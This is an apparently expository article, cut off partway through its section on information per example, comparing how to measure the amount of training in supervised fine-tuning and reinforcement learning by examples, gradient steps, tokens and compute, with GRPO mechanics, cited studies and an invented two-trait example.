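# Comparing the amount of training in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

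## What does it mean to give a model a dose of training?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main methods for changing how a language model behaves after its initial training on general text. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example responses. In RL, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. Developers use both methods to build skills, such as mathematics, and to instil traits, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. A trait is measured by how often the behaviour appears on test prompts. For example, a model that asks for confirmation in 30 of 100 tests where it is about to delete something shows that trait at 30%.

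Researchers sometimes want to know whether one trait is easier to instil than another. "Easier" has to mean that the same amount of training, or dose, produces more change. Counting examples might be enough to compare doses if both traits came from SFT on similar data, but it is unclear what to count if one came from SFT and the other from RL. Training has no standard unit of dose like the milligram in medicine. Researchers could measure the dose in examples, steps, tokens or computation, and the ratio between two runs' doses can differ by a factor of twenty depending on the unit.

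### How supervised fine-tuning works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a response, it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response after the prompt $x$. The notation for this probability is $\pi(y|x)$, where $\pi$ stands for the model because RL researchers call it a policy.

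The data for SFT are demonstrations, each a prompt with a response to imitate. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\beta$ is the source of the demonstrations (such as human writers or a different model), and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The loss is large when the model gives the demonstrations a low probability. Because the logarithm turns a product over tokens into a sum, each token of a demonstration contributes its own small correction. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the loss from the initial training, applied to different data. The main change is that trainers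 mask the prompt, so the model learns to produce responses but not to predict what users type.

The software works through the demonstrations in batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights increases the loss fastest, and then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Each of these updates is a step, and one pass through all the demonstrations is an epoch.

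### How reinforcement learning works

In RL, the trainer supplies prompts and a way of scoring responses, but no responses to copy. The current model samples a response, called a rollout, and a reward function scores it. The reward function may be a program that checks an answer or a second model that judges quality. The term RL can also cover methods that learn from a fixed store of old responses, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two methods, reserves it for online RL, where the model keeps producing new responses as it changes. Online RL dominates current practice. Responses sampled from the current model are called on-policy data.

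Most RL on language models uses a policy gradient. Shenfeld and colleagues set its loss beside the SFT loss. For a batch of $n$ rollouts it comes to

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \log \pi(y_i|x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is a response the model sampled for the prompt $x_i$, so the average is over the model's own responses instead of demonstrations. The new term $A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how much better this response scored than other responses to the same prompt. A step raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Responses with zero advantage contribute nothing to the step.

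*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to estimate the advantage. One GRPO step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample a group of rollouts for each from the current model.
2. Score every rollout.
3. Within each group, subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, and every token in that rollout gets the same value.
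4. Update the weights, pushing the above-average rollouts up and the below-average ones down.

The full method also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. It may add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model (the model before the training under study). Trainers may take more than one gradient step on the same rollouts. Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice for policy-gradient methods, and *DeepSeekMath* took one. "RL steps" in a report can therefore mean either rounds of sampling or updates to the weights.

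Some numbers make the third item concrete. Suppose the reward is 1 when a response states its uncertainty and 0 when it does not, and 4 rollouts out of 16 earn the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each good rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each bad one −0.58. If only one rollout in 16 earns the reward, that one gets +3.87. The same response with the same score pushes the model more than twice as hard because its neighbours did worse. If all 16 score alike, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, although the machines generated and graded 16 responses. (Some trainers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the first two cases but not the third.)

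### Two differences that matter

Set side by side, the two losses differ in who wrote the responses and in whether bad responses get pushed down. SFT draws on a fixed outside source and contains only responses to imitate. RL draws on the model itself, failures included, and usually gives the failures a negative weight. Shenfeld and colleagues single out these same two features, and they built an experiment that separates them by running four training objectives:

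| | Bad responses left alone | Bad responses pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Model being trained writes the responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Responses come from a fixed outside source | SFT | SimPO |

In 1–0 Reinforce, a correct response gets weight 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, which amounts to sampling from the model and running SFT on the correct answers. SimPO trains on pairs of good and bad responses from an outside source and makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one.

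So the border between the methods is softer than the two names suggest. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) contains a short proof of how soft. Take $N$ responses sampled from the model, of which $N_+$ pass a yes-or-no check. A step of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, then equals an SFT step on the passing responses multiplied by $N_+/N$. The direction is the same and only the length differs. But the length matters for anyone counting doses: if one response in 16 passes, the REINFORCE step covers a sixteenth of the distance, with the same surviving data and the same learning rate. (That holds for plain gradient descent. The optimizers in common use rescale gradients and would blur the ratio.)

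Conversely, Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. The implied reward for a response that exactly matches the demonstration is one divided by the model's probability of producing it, and the reward for any other response is zero. A less likely demonstration therefore gets a larger reward, which offsets how rarely the model would sample it. This is why SFT can teach a response that the model would almost never produce on its own, whereas RL can't until that response appears in a rollout.

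Training data can also be more or less the model's own output. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples responses from a model once, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. At the first step, the model is training on its own responses, but as training changes the model, those responses become less like what it would now write. *DeepSeekMath* compared RFT with a version that keeps resampling from the current model. The two did about equally well early in training, and the resampling version did better later.

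### Spending, displacement and response

People who talk about how much training a model received may have any of three quantities in mind.

The input is the examples, gradient steps, tokens and computation used in training. Displacement is how far training moved the model, either in its outputs or in its weights. The response is the change in the rate of the behaviour that training targeted. In a drug trial, the equivalent quantities are easy to keep separate (milligrams swallowed, concentration in the blood, change in symptoms), but comparisons of SFT and RL often switch from one to another.

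*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows how much they differ. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a synthetic counting task, once with GRPO and once with RFT, using the same prompts and answer checker. On two of the prompt sets, one easy and one of mixed difficulty, both methods had the same budget of 19,200 sampled responses. The base model scored 67.3% on the test.

| Run | Responses used | Training tokens | Gradient steps | Test accuracy |
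|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, easy prompts | 13,834 | 47.2M | 6,920 | 65.9% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 19,200 | 12.4M | 300 | 74.3% |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 7,961 | 15.9M | 1,992 | 69.6% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 19,200 | 23.0M | 300 | 78.8% |

RFT and GRPO got the same amount of training in each pair when measured by responses sampled. When measured by gradient steps, RFT got 23 times as much as GRPO on the easy prompts and almost 7 times as much on the mixed ones. When measured by tokens, RFT got nearly four times as much on the easy prompts, but GRPO got about one and a half times as much on the mixed ones. Accuracy did not track any of these units, and the run with the most steps and tokens finished slightly below where it began. Chaudhry left tokens and steps unequal on purpose, since learning from failures is part of what distinguishes GRPO. The table leaves out the 27 extra runs he used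 to tune RFT, which covered nine configurations for each of three prompt sets. He used a single untuned recipe for GRPO. The results are modest evidence that GRPO is the better method, because they come from one task and one base model, with three runs per condition, and he added the table's comparisons after seeing the test results. They also show that the comparison of training amounts depends on the unit, which needs no replication because it is a matter of arithmetic.

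The measured response to training also depends on how the model's answers are generated. Chaudhry's accuracies above come from greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token. When he sampled responses at random, the base model scored 42.5% and the RFT models 51% to 54%, so RFT clearly raised the sampled score though it had barely changed the greedy one. A control run that rewarded the model for stating an answer in the right format, whether or not it was correct, raised the sampled score to 60.3%, while its greedy score fell below the base model's. The sampled rate is the natural choice for a trait, because the concern is how often a behaviour appears in ordinary use. Whichever measure is chosen, it has to be the same for both traits.

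Displacement is the quantity that people most easily mistake for a dose. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) measured the size of the weight change in models trained each way and found an average of about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT, a ratio of more than 200. On its own, that ratio could mean that the SFT models received 200 times the training, that SFT is a less precise method, or that the SFT runs were longer. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how far SFT and RL models had moved when they reached the same performance on the new task. This makes displacement a result of the experiment, but leaves open how much training each model received.

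### What a common unit would have to do

A usable unit of dose must first be measurable in both supervised fine-tuning and RL. The number of demonstrations fails this requirement because RL has none. Counting rollouts as demonstrations assumes that a model's response that failed grading is worth the same as a response written by an expert.

The unit would also have to predict how much a trait changes in response to training. Electricity bills can be measured under both methods, but nobody expects a trait to strengthen in proportion to them. The unit also must not depend on the trait, because then two traits would be measured in different units and couldn't be compared directly.

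A unit of dose can both predict the response and be independent of the trait if it only has to predict the response within each trait. For any one trait, a given dose should produce the same response whichever method delivered it, and the dose should be computed without reference to the trait. The curve relating dose to response can then differ between traits, and that difference is what "easier" means. If the unit had to predict the same response for every trait, no trait could be easier than another. Displacement is awkward as a dose because it is partly an effect of the training. Using it would measure how much behaviour changed per unit of movement, which may be worth knowing but is different from how much effort the trait took.

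### Trait, method and dose

Without such a unit, a difference between a trait trained by SFT and another trained by RL could have three explanations. Models may take up one trait more readily than the other, one method may be better at instilling traits of any kind, or one run may just have received more training. The data from such a comparison are not enough to separate these effects. A unit that met the conditions above would rule out both method and dose as explanations. Failing that, training each trait by both methods would at least separate the effect of the trait from that of the method.

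Unmatched doses are a problem in published work too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares SFT and RL results across a series of model checkpoints and acknowledges the limits of this comparison. The SFT scores are the best ones reached, the RL scores come from the ends of runs, and nobody has established that the training budgets match. The paper therefore draws a conclusion only about the order in which checkpoints become responsive to different kinds of training, and claims no numerical equivalence between the procedures. That caution is right, but a claim that one trait was easier to train than another can't be limited to order in the same way, because it is about the size of the effects.

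### An invented example

The following hypothetical example uses round numbers and applies each candidate unit to the same pair of training runs. A laboratory makes two copies of a base model. It trains one copy to ask before taking an irreversible action (trait A) and the other to state its uncertainty (trait B).

| | Trait A: asks before an irreversible action | Trait B: states uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
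| Method | SFT | RL, with GRPO |
| Rate before training | 30% | 1% |
| Rate after training | 90% | 90% |
| Material | 2,000 demonstrations | 500 prompts, 16 rollouts each time a prompt comes up |
| Response length | 300 tokens | 300 tokens |
| Batch | 32 demonstrations a step | 25 prompts a step |
| Passes through the material | 2 | 4 |

The reward for trait B is 1 if the response states uncertainty where it should and 0 otherwise. Each batch of rollouts gets one gradient step. The sizes are plausible for a narrow trait. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a large model, likewise sampled 16 responses per prompt for its reasoning stage, but used 256 prompts a step. For coding, it sampled 64 responses per prompt. Chaudhry used 8 prompts a step and 8 responses per prompt. For SFT, Jiang and colleagues describe a model that did well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully prepared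 examples.

Which trait the model seems to have learned more easily depends on how we count the training. If we compare 500 prompts for trait B with 2,000 demonstrations for trait A, trait B seems easier, especially since it had to increase more. But the model answered each prompt 16 times on every pass, and a grader read every answer. Counting all those answers makes trait A seem easier. Trait B also started at 1%, so a group of 16 answers would usually contain none to reward and teach the model nothing, while every demonstration for trait A showed the behaviour from the first step. Whether the groups with no rewarded answers count towards the dose depends on the unit used to measure it.

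## Can examples, gradient steps, tokens or compute be matched across the two methods?

Researchers can count examples, gradient steps, tokens and compute in both SFT and RL, but these terms often refer to different things in the two methods.

### Examples

In SFT, an example is a demonstration, and the only ambiguity is whether to count repeats. Trait A in the invented example has 2,000 demonstrations and the model trains on each one twice, so the count is either 2,000 or 4,000.

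In RL, an example could be a prompt (500 for trait B), a presentation of a prompt (2,000, because each prompt comes up four times) or a rollout (32,000, because the model answers 16 times at each presentation). Compared with trait A, trait B got a quarter as many examples counted by prompt, half as many counted by presentation, or eight times as many counted by rollout. If only distinct responses count, it got sixteen times as many, because the model writes new text on every pass while SFT repeats the same 2,000 demonstrations. The number of prompts is still the right count for estimating how much material people must write or collect.

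A rollout resembles a demonstration more than a prompt does, because both are responses that enter the loss. But many rollouts have no effect, because a GRPO group in which all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, gives no gradient. (If the loss includes a KL penalty, the penalty still gives one, but it pulls the model towards the base model and has nothing to do with the trait.) If every rollout shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures is

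$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

At trait B's starting rate of 1%, this comes to $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, since the last term is negligible. A batch of 25 prompts would at first contain about four groups the model could learn from, and the other 21 would take just as much compute to generate. At a rate of 30%, over 99% of groups are mixed. At 90%, the share falls back to about 81%, because many groups are all successes.

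These figures are upper limits because they assume that the model shows the behaviour equally often on every prompt. If the rate varies between prompts, mixed groups are rarer for the same average rate. In the extreme case, a model that always states its uncertainty on 1% of prompts and never on the rest has an average rate of 1% but no mixed groups.

Counting only the rollouts in mixed groups, or only the successful ones, violates the condition that the dose be independent of the trait. Both counts depend on how often the model already shows the trait and rise as training works, so they partly measure the response to training.

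Trainers can also raise the share of useful groups by choosing their prompts. Jiang and colleagues describe methods that pick prompts of intermediate difficulty, and others that train only on the most informative rollouts. The final count of prompts doesn't include the compute used to select them. *GradAlign* (2026) runs trial rollouts on candidate prompts and keeps those whose gradients agree with the gradient on a validation set. This selection adds about 65% to the compute of the update itself.

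### A comparison matched by prompts, then by rollouts

The choice of unit changed the result of a comparison in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies had found that RL on mathematics improves reasoning in other subjects much more than SFT on mathematics does. Hou and colleagues suspected that SFT had received less data.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 17,391 mathematics problems. The RL run used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. For SFT, they paired each problem with one correct response, taken either from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, or from the model their RL run produced. They sampled up to 128 responses per problem and dropped problems with no correct response, which left 15,607 demonstrations from the larger model and 14,512 from the RL-trained one. They tested the trained models on five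 mathematics benchmarks and twelve general reasoning benchmarks.

With prompts matched in this way, the two methods did about equally well on mathematics. On general reasoning, RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, while SFT raised it to 38.7 when trained on the RL-trained model's responses and to 34.9 when trained on the larger model's. But RL had trained on eight responses per prompt and SFT on one, so Hou and colleagues rebuilt the SFT dataset to match RL in other ways.

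| What they matched | Demonstrations for SFT | General reasoning after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | about 15,000 | well below RL |
| Prompts that RL solved at least once | about 10,000 | better than with all prompts |
| Correct rollouts | about 39,600 | slightly below RL |
| All rollouts, right or wrong | about 138,300 | about equal to RL |

When they matched all rollouts, SFT on the RL-trained model's responses scored 43.7 and RL scored 43.8. A mixture with 10% of its responses from the larger model scored 44.4. They concluded that the supposed weakness of SFT depends on how much data it gets and where the data come from. The source matters because, with the larger model's responses alone, about nine times as many demonstrations raised the score only from 34.9 to 36.7. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

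More demonstrations also mean more compute, so they compared runs with roughly equal compute. Training for three passes on the 39,623 correct responses takes about as much compute as one pass on the full set, but it gave lower general-reasoning scores. Repeated passes over a half, a quarter or an eighth of the rollouts also gave lower scores. They concluded that the number of different responses matters more for SFT than the compute spent on them.

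The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence about dose. The fully matched dataset contains 98,641 wrong responses. SFT makes these responses more likely, whereas GRPO would usually make them less likely, so the two methods can have opposite effects even when the number of examples is the same. The best demonstrations came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT was partly copying RL's results. Each score comes from a single training run, and the published standard errors of about 0.4 points account only for the choice of test questions.

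The general-reasoning average may also reflect answer format as well as reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the SFT model trained on the larger model's responses scored 1.1%, far worse than guessing, most likely because the scoring program didn't recognise the form of its answers. When prompts were matched, RL beat SFT trained on the RL-trained model's responses by 5.1 points, of which MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for 3.7.

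In the study's RL run, far fewer groups were mixed than the formula for mixed groups predicts. About 29% of the rollouts were correct, so about 93% of groups of eight would have been mixed if all problems had been equally hard. But only about 10,000 of the 17,391 problems ever produced a correct rollout, so at least 42% of groups gave no gradient.

### Gradient steps

In the invented example, SFT takes 125 gradient steps and RL takes 80. But an SFT step for trait A averages over 32 demonstrations, while an RL step for trait B averages over 400 rollouts. The steps may also move the weights by very different distances.

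The way a trainer splits batches can reverse which method takes more gradient steps. Hou and colleagues generated rollouts for 128 prompts at a time, then split them into two mini-batches of 64 prompts and updated the model after each. If the laboratory training trait B did the same, RL would take 160 steps instead of 80, which is more than SFT, with no change in the number of rollouts or tokens.

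The length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate, a setting that scales every update, and this is because of Adam, the optimizer that trainers typically use for both methods. In plain gradient descent, the update is the gradient times the learning rate, so a gradient half as large moves the weights half as far. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight: $m$, the average of its recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. It changes the weight by

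$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose every gradient in a run were 16 times smaller. Then $m$ would be 16 times smaller and so would $\sqrt{v}$, and the update would be almost exactly the same. A weight whose gradient is steady moves by about $\eta$ at each step, whether that gradient is 0.1 or 0.0001. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less, because the changes cancel out in $m$ but not in $v$. The length of a step therefore follows the learning rate and the consistency of the gradients, and hardly depends on their size.

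We proved earlier that, with one success in 16 responses, a REINFORCE step is one sixteenth as long as an SFT step on the successful response. Under Adam, however, if that factor persists through the run, it cancels out and the two steps become about equally long. Similarly, when only four of trait B's 25 groups are mixed, the step needn't be much shorter than when all 25 are, but its direction is less reliable because it is based on fewer groups.

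Typical learning rates differ widely between the methods. Hou and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, used $10^{-6}$ for their main RL runs and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT, a fiftyfold difference. (The learning rate also affects how much the model forgets.)

One possible correction is to multiply the number of steps by the learning rate, which gives a rough upper limit on how far any single weight can move. With Hou and colleagues' learning rates, the product is 0.00125 for trait A and 0.00008 for trait B. This correction lowers the ratio of RL training to SFT training from 0.64 to 0.064.

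An experiment by Limozin and colleagues suggests that, at least within RL, the product of steps and learning rate is a better guide to the amount of training than the number of steps. They began with a model that had already gone through SFT and averaged 52.2 on six mathematics benchmarks. RL for 500 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ raised the average to 57.0, and RL for 50 steps at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ raised it to 55.6. The short run gave about 70% of the improvement with 10% of the steps. Its product of steps and learning rate was 50% of the long run's, which is much closer to 70%. But RL often makes its largest gains early, so the short run might have looked efficient by any measure.

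The settings matter in SFT too. Limozin and colleagues trained the same base model on the same dataset with another group's settings, which used a tenth of the learning rate, twice the batch size and a different learning-rate schedule. The average score was 48.3, compared with 53.8 under their own settings. Counted by distinct demonstrations, the two runs had the same amount of training.

Software errors can also make the recorded amount of training wrong. To save memory, trainers often split a batch into micro-batches and add up the gradients before updating the weights. A bug in one memory-saving mode of DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, let only the first micro-batch's gradients reach the optimizer. The model processed every demonstration, but most could not affect the weights. Fixing the bug raised the affected SFT setup's average score from 48.3 to 53.4 without changing the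 nominal number of examples or steps.

Counting steps works well when everything else about the training is the same. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained two checkpoints of one model, from different points in its initial training, on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards for 500 updates. Over 16 runs each, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one 4.5. Both received the same amount of training by every measure, so the difference must come from the starting models. The same reasoning could apply to a comparison of two traits if both were trained with the same method and settings, but it doesn't show how many RL steps are equivalent to one SFT step.

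### Tokens

Unlike counts of examples or steps, token counts reflect the length of responses. In the invented example, SFT trains on 4,000 responses of 300 tokens each, or 1.2 million tokens. RL trains on 32,000 responses of the same length, or 9.6 million tokens, which is eight times as many.

RL has two token counts, one for the tokens the model generates and one for the tokens it trains on. The counts are equal for trait B because each rollout enters the loss once. They differ when a trainer reuses rollouts. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) presents a method that keeps old rollouts and trains on them again, so it needs less generation than ordinary GRPO for the same amount of training.

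A token's weight also depends on the loss formula, so matching tokens is questionable even between two RL methods. GRPO, as Hou and colleagues write it, averages over the tokens within each response and then over the responses. DAPO, a variant that *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses for its RL stage, averages over all tokens at once. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, GRPO weights the two responses equally, so each token in the short one counts ten times as much as a token in the long one. DAPO weights all 1,100 tokens equally, which gives the long response ten times the weight of the short one.

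The standard SFT loss averages over all response tokens in a batch, but Limozin and colleagues found that some popular software averaged within each mini-batch first and then across mini-batches. Tokens in mini-batches with short responses therefore counted for more. Fixing this raised the average score by less than a point, a much smaller effect than that of the DeepSpeed bug.

Rollout length can also change during RL. In one of Limozin and colleagues' runs, the average response shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700, so a fixed number of tokens would cover about a third more rollouts at the end than at the start. Trait training could instead lengthen responses, for instance if the model learns to use more words to state its uncertainty.

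Token counts measure how much text entered the loss, but not how much the model could learn from it. Each token of a demonstration in supervised fine-tuning is its own target, while all the tokens in a reinforcement learning rollout share one score, so a token can carry very different amounts of information in the two methods. Token counts are more useful as a starting point for estimating compute.

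### Compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Most of a language model's computation is multiplying weights by the signals passing through the network and adding up the results. Each weight accounts for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with $N$ weights takes about $2N$ operations per token.

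Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on the signals at each layer and how it depends on each weight. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about $4N$, bringing the total to about $6N$ operations per training token. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* and *GradAlign* both take this estimate from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. It leaves out some of the operations that relate each token to the earlier ones, which increase with the length of the text.

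Generating a token needs only a forward pass, or about $2N$ operations, as long as the software stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds the two parts together for each round of RL:

$$\text{FLOPs} = 2N D_{\text{samp}} + 6N D_{\text{upd}}$$

Here $D_{\text{samp}}$ and $D_{\text{upd}}$ are the numbers of tokens in sampling and in updates. For trait B, both are 9.6 million over the whole run, so the total is $76.8N$ million operations. SFT for trait A takes $6N$ operations on each of 1.2 million tokens, or $7.2N$ million in total. If the two copies come from the same base model, $N$ cancels, and RL used about 10.7 times as much compute as SFT.

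That ratio depends on which operations the researcher counts. If the trainer applies a KL penalty, the base model must also process each rollout as a reference, which adds $2N$ per token and raises the ratio to 13.3. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) also counts a forward pass in which the model that wrote the rollouts recomputes their probabilities. This brings its total to about $12N$ per response token, excluding prompts, and the ratio to 16. *BREAD* (2025) counts only $6N$ per rollout token and nothing extra for generation, which lowers the ratio to 8. *Neural Thickets* (2026) arrives at $8N$ by including the reference model but not generation, so two papers with the same total may be counting different operations.

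Prompts also affect the ratio, because the model processes them even when the trainer masks them. If the prompts in the invented example were 300 tokens long, and the software processed each prompt once for the whole group during generation, the ratio would fall from 10.7 to about 9.4.

Counting the work of making the demonstrations can change the ratio more than any of these choices. If people write them, that work doesn't appear in the count of operations. If a model writes them, it may make many failed attempts for each one the trainer keeps. *Reuse your FLOPs* includes the compute used to generate the stored solutions that its method relies on. Suppose that a model of the same size as the base model needed ten attempts for each of trait A's 2,000 demonstrations. Generating them would take $12N$ million operations, more than the SFT run itself, and the ratio would drop from 10.7 to 4.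 Hou and colleagues' best demonstrations came from an RL-trained model, so a full count of the compute behind them would include an RL run. If a second model grades the rollouts for trait B, its compute belongs in the RL total.

Compute is the right unit for deciding how to allocate a training budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used it to divide resources between initial training and RL in small models that play chess. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Limozin and colleagues compared methods by compute and found that SFT followed by 50 steps of RL took $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ operations, while two methods that mix SFT and RL took $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ and scored lower on mathematics. Both results are about how to use compute, and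 they hold even if an operation used for SFT teaches something different from an operation used for RL.

Even within RL, compute is an imperfect measure of the amount of training, because the same compute can improve one skill by different amounts under one algorithm, depending on how it is used. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared runs with 64 rollouts per prompt and runs with 5 on school-level mathematics problems. The runs with 64 rollouts improved faster per step and per training example. But early in training, the runs with 5 improved more for the same compute, and the runs with 64 caught up only later. Extra rollouts give a better estimate of which responses are above average, but at some point the compute would help more if it were used on new prompts.

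### Time on the machines

Some RL studies measure compute by how long the hardware runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour. It fits an S-shaped curve to the pass rate against the logarithm of GPU-hours, so the pass rate rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. The gain from doubling the compute therefore depends on how much the run has already used.

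*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted its curves once with GPU-hours and once with optimizer steps, and reached similar conclusions. Each step took longer as rollouts grew longer, but GPU-hours still rose regularly with the number of steps. So the choice between the two measures may not matter much when researchers follow one RL recipe over time.

The difference between counting operations and counting GPU-hours matters more when comparing RL with SFT, because generation takes up much more of the time in RL than its share of the operations suggests. By the $8N$ estimate, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. But the model has to write a response one token at a time, whereas it can process all the tokens of an existing response together. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to speed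 up RL, generation can take up most of the time in a step. When every rollout must finish before the update, the slowest one determines how long generation takes. SFT doesn't generate responses, so a ratio of 10.7 in operations could be considerably larger in GPU-hours.

GPU-hours also depend on the software. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, standard SFT took 156.3 GPU-hours, and a variant that reweights the training examples took 181.8 for the same number of steps. Compute estimates based on the number of weights avoid this variation but leave out other operations that take time. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), for example, excludes communication between processors and data loading, on the grounds that these are common to all the methods it compares. That is reasonable when comparing versions of RL, but less safe when comparing RL with SFT, because SFT doesn't require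 the machines to switch between generating and training.

### Converting the invented example

The table below applies these units to the two runs. It uses Hou and colleagues' learning rates, counts $8N$ operations for each RL token and leaves out prompts, graders and the cost of making demonstrations.

| Unit | Trait A, by SFT | Trait B, by RL | RL dose relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 2,000 | 500 | 0.25 |
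| Prompt presentations | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Responses in the loss, with repeats | 4,000 | 32,000 | 8 |
| Distinct responses | 2,000 | 32,000 | 16 |
| Gradient steps | 125 | 80 | 0.64 |
| Steps × learning rate | 0.00125 | 0.00008 | 0.064 |
| Trained tokens | 1.2 million | 9.6 million | 8 |
| Compute, in operations | $7.2N$ million | $76.8N$ million | 10.7 |

Trait A rose by 60 percentage points and trait B by 89. Trait B gained about six times as much as trait A per distinct prompt and about 2.3 times as much per gradient step, but trait A gained about seven times as much as trait B per unit of compute. These comparisons treat a percentage point as the same amount of change at any starting rate, which is doubtful. Nothing in the data shows which unit is right, so a researcher who reports only one is also choosing which trait appears to have gained more for the same amount of training.

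Rerunning the training with equal amounts wouldn't help much either. To match SFT's compute, the laboratory would have to stop RL after seven or eight steps. If trait B still appeared in about 1% of rollouts, the model would have produced only about 30 successes in 3,000 attempts. Trait B would look nearly impossible to train, mainly because the run ended before RL had enough successes to learn from.

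The laboratory could instead increase SFT compute to match RL, which would take about 21 passes through the 2,000 demonstrations. But Hou and colleagues' fixed-compute check suggests that repeated passes are a poor substitute for new responses, so the extra compute might add little to trait A. Writing more demonstrations would avoid the repetition but widen the gap in distinct prompts from 4:1 to more than 40:1.

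## How much information does each method deliver per example?

Information theory measures in bits how much a model could learn from its training data. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, called its surprisal, so less likely outcomes carry more information.

SFT seems to deliver far more information per example than RL. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that a demonstration delivers a number of bits proportional to its length, while a rollout delivers about one bit however long it is.

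### Bits from a reward

Suppose the reward is 1 when a rollout shows the trait and 0 when it doesn't, and that the model shows the trait with probability $p$. The average information in one reward is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A yes-or-no reward carries the most information, an average of one bit, when the success rate is 50%. The average falls to 0.88 bits at 30% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but occurs about once in a hundred rollouts, while each failure carries about 0.014 bits. The average also falls as the success rate rises above 50%, reaching 0.47 bits at 90%.

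The rollout's text adds nothing to this total, because the model wrote it. Thinking Machines Lab proves this for REINFORCE, where the update is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. Given the training so far, that gradient depends only on the model and what it sampled. Any information in the update about the reward function must therefore come through the advantage, and can't exceed the advantage's entropy. The proof covers policy-gradient methods, but an algorithm that also trained the model to predict its environment could learn more from each episode.

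GRPO's scaling of rewards within a group doesn't raise the limit. Sixteen yes-or-no rewards carry at most 16 bits, and the scaling loses some of them, since a group of all successes and a group of all failures both produce advantages of zero. A finer grading scale does raise the limit, and with ten equally likely grades, each reward would carry 3.3 bits.

### Bits from a demonstration

The surprisal of a demonstration, $-\log_2 \pi(y|x)$, is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. This is the SFT loss for that demonstration, measured in bits. A token adds one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and nothing if the model is certain of it.

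Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical loss on language-model datasets at about one bit per token. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it. Learning something that generalises to new prompts should take fewer bits.

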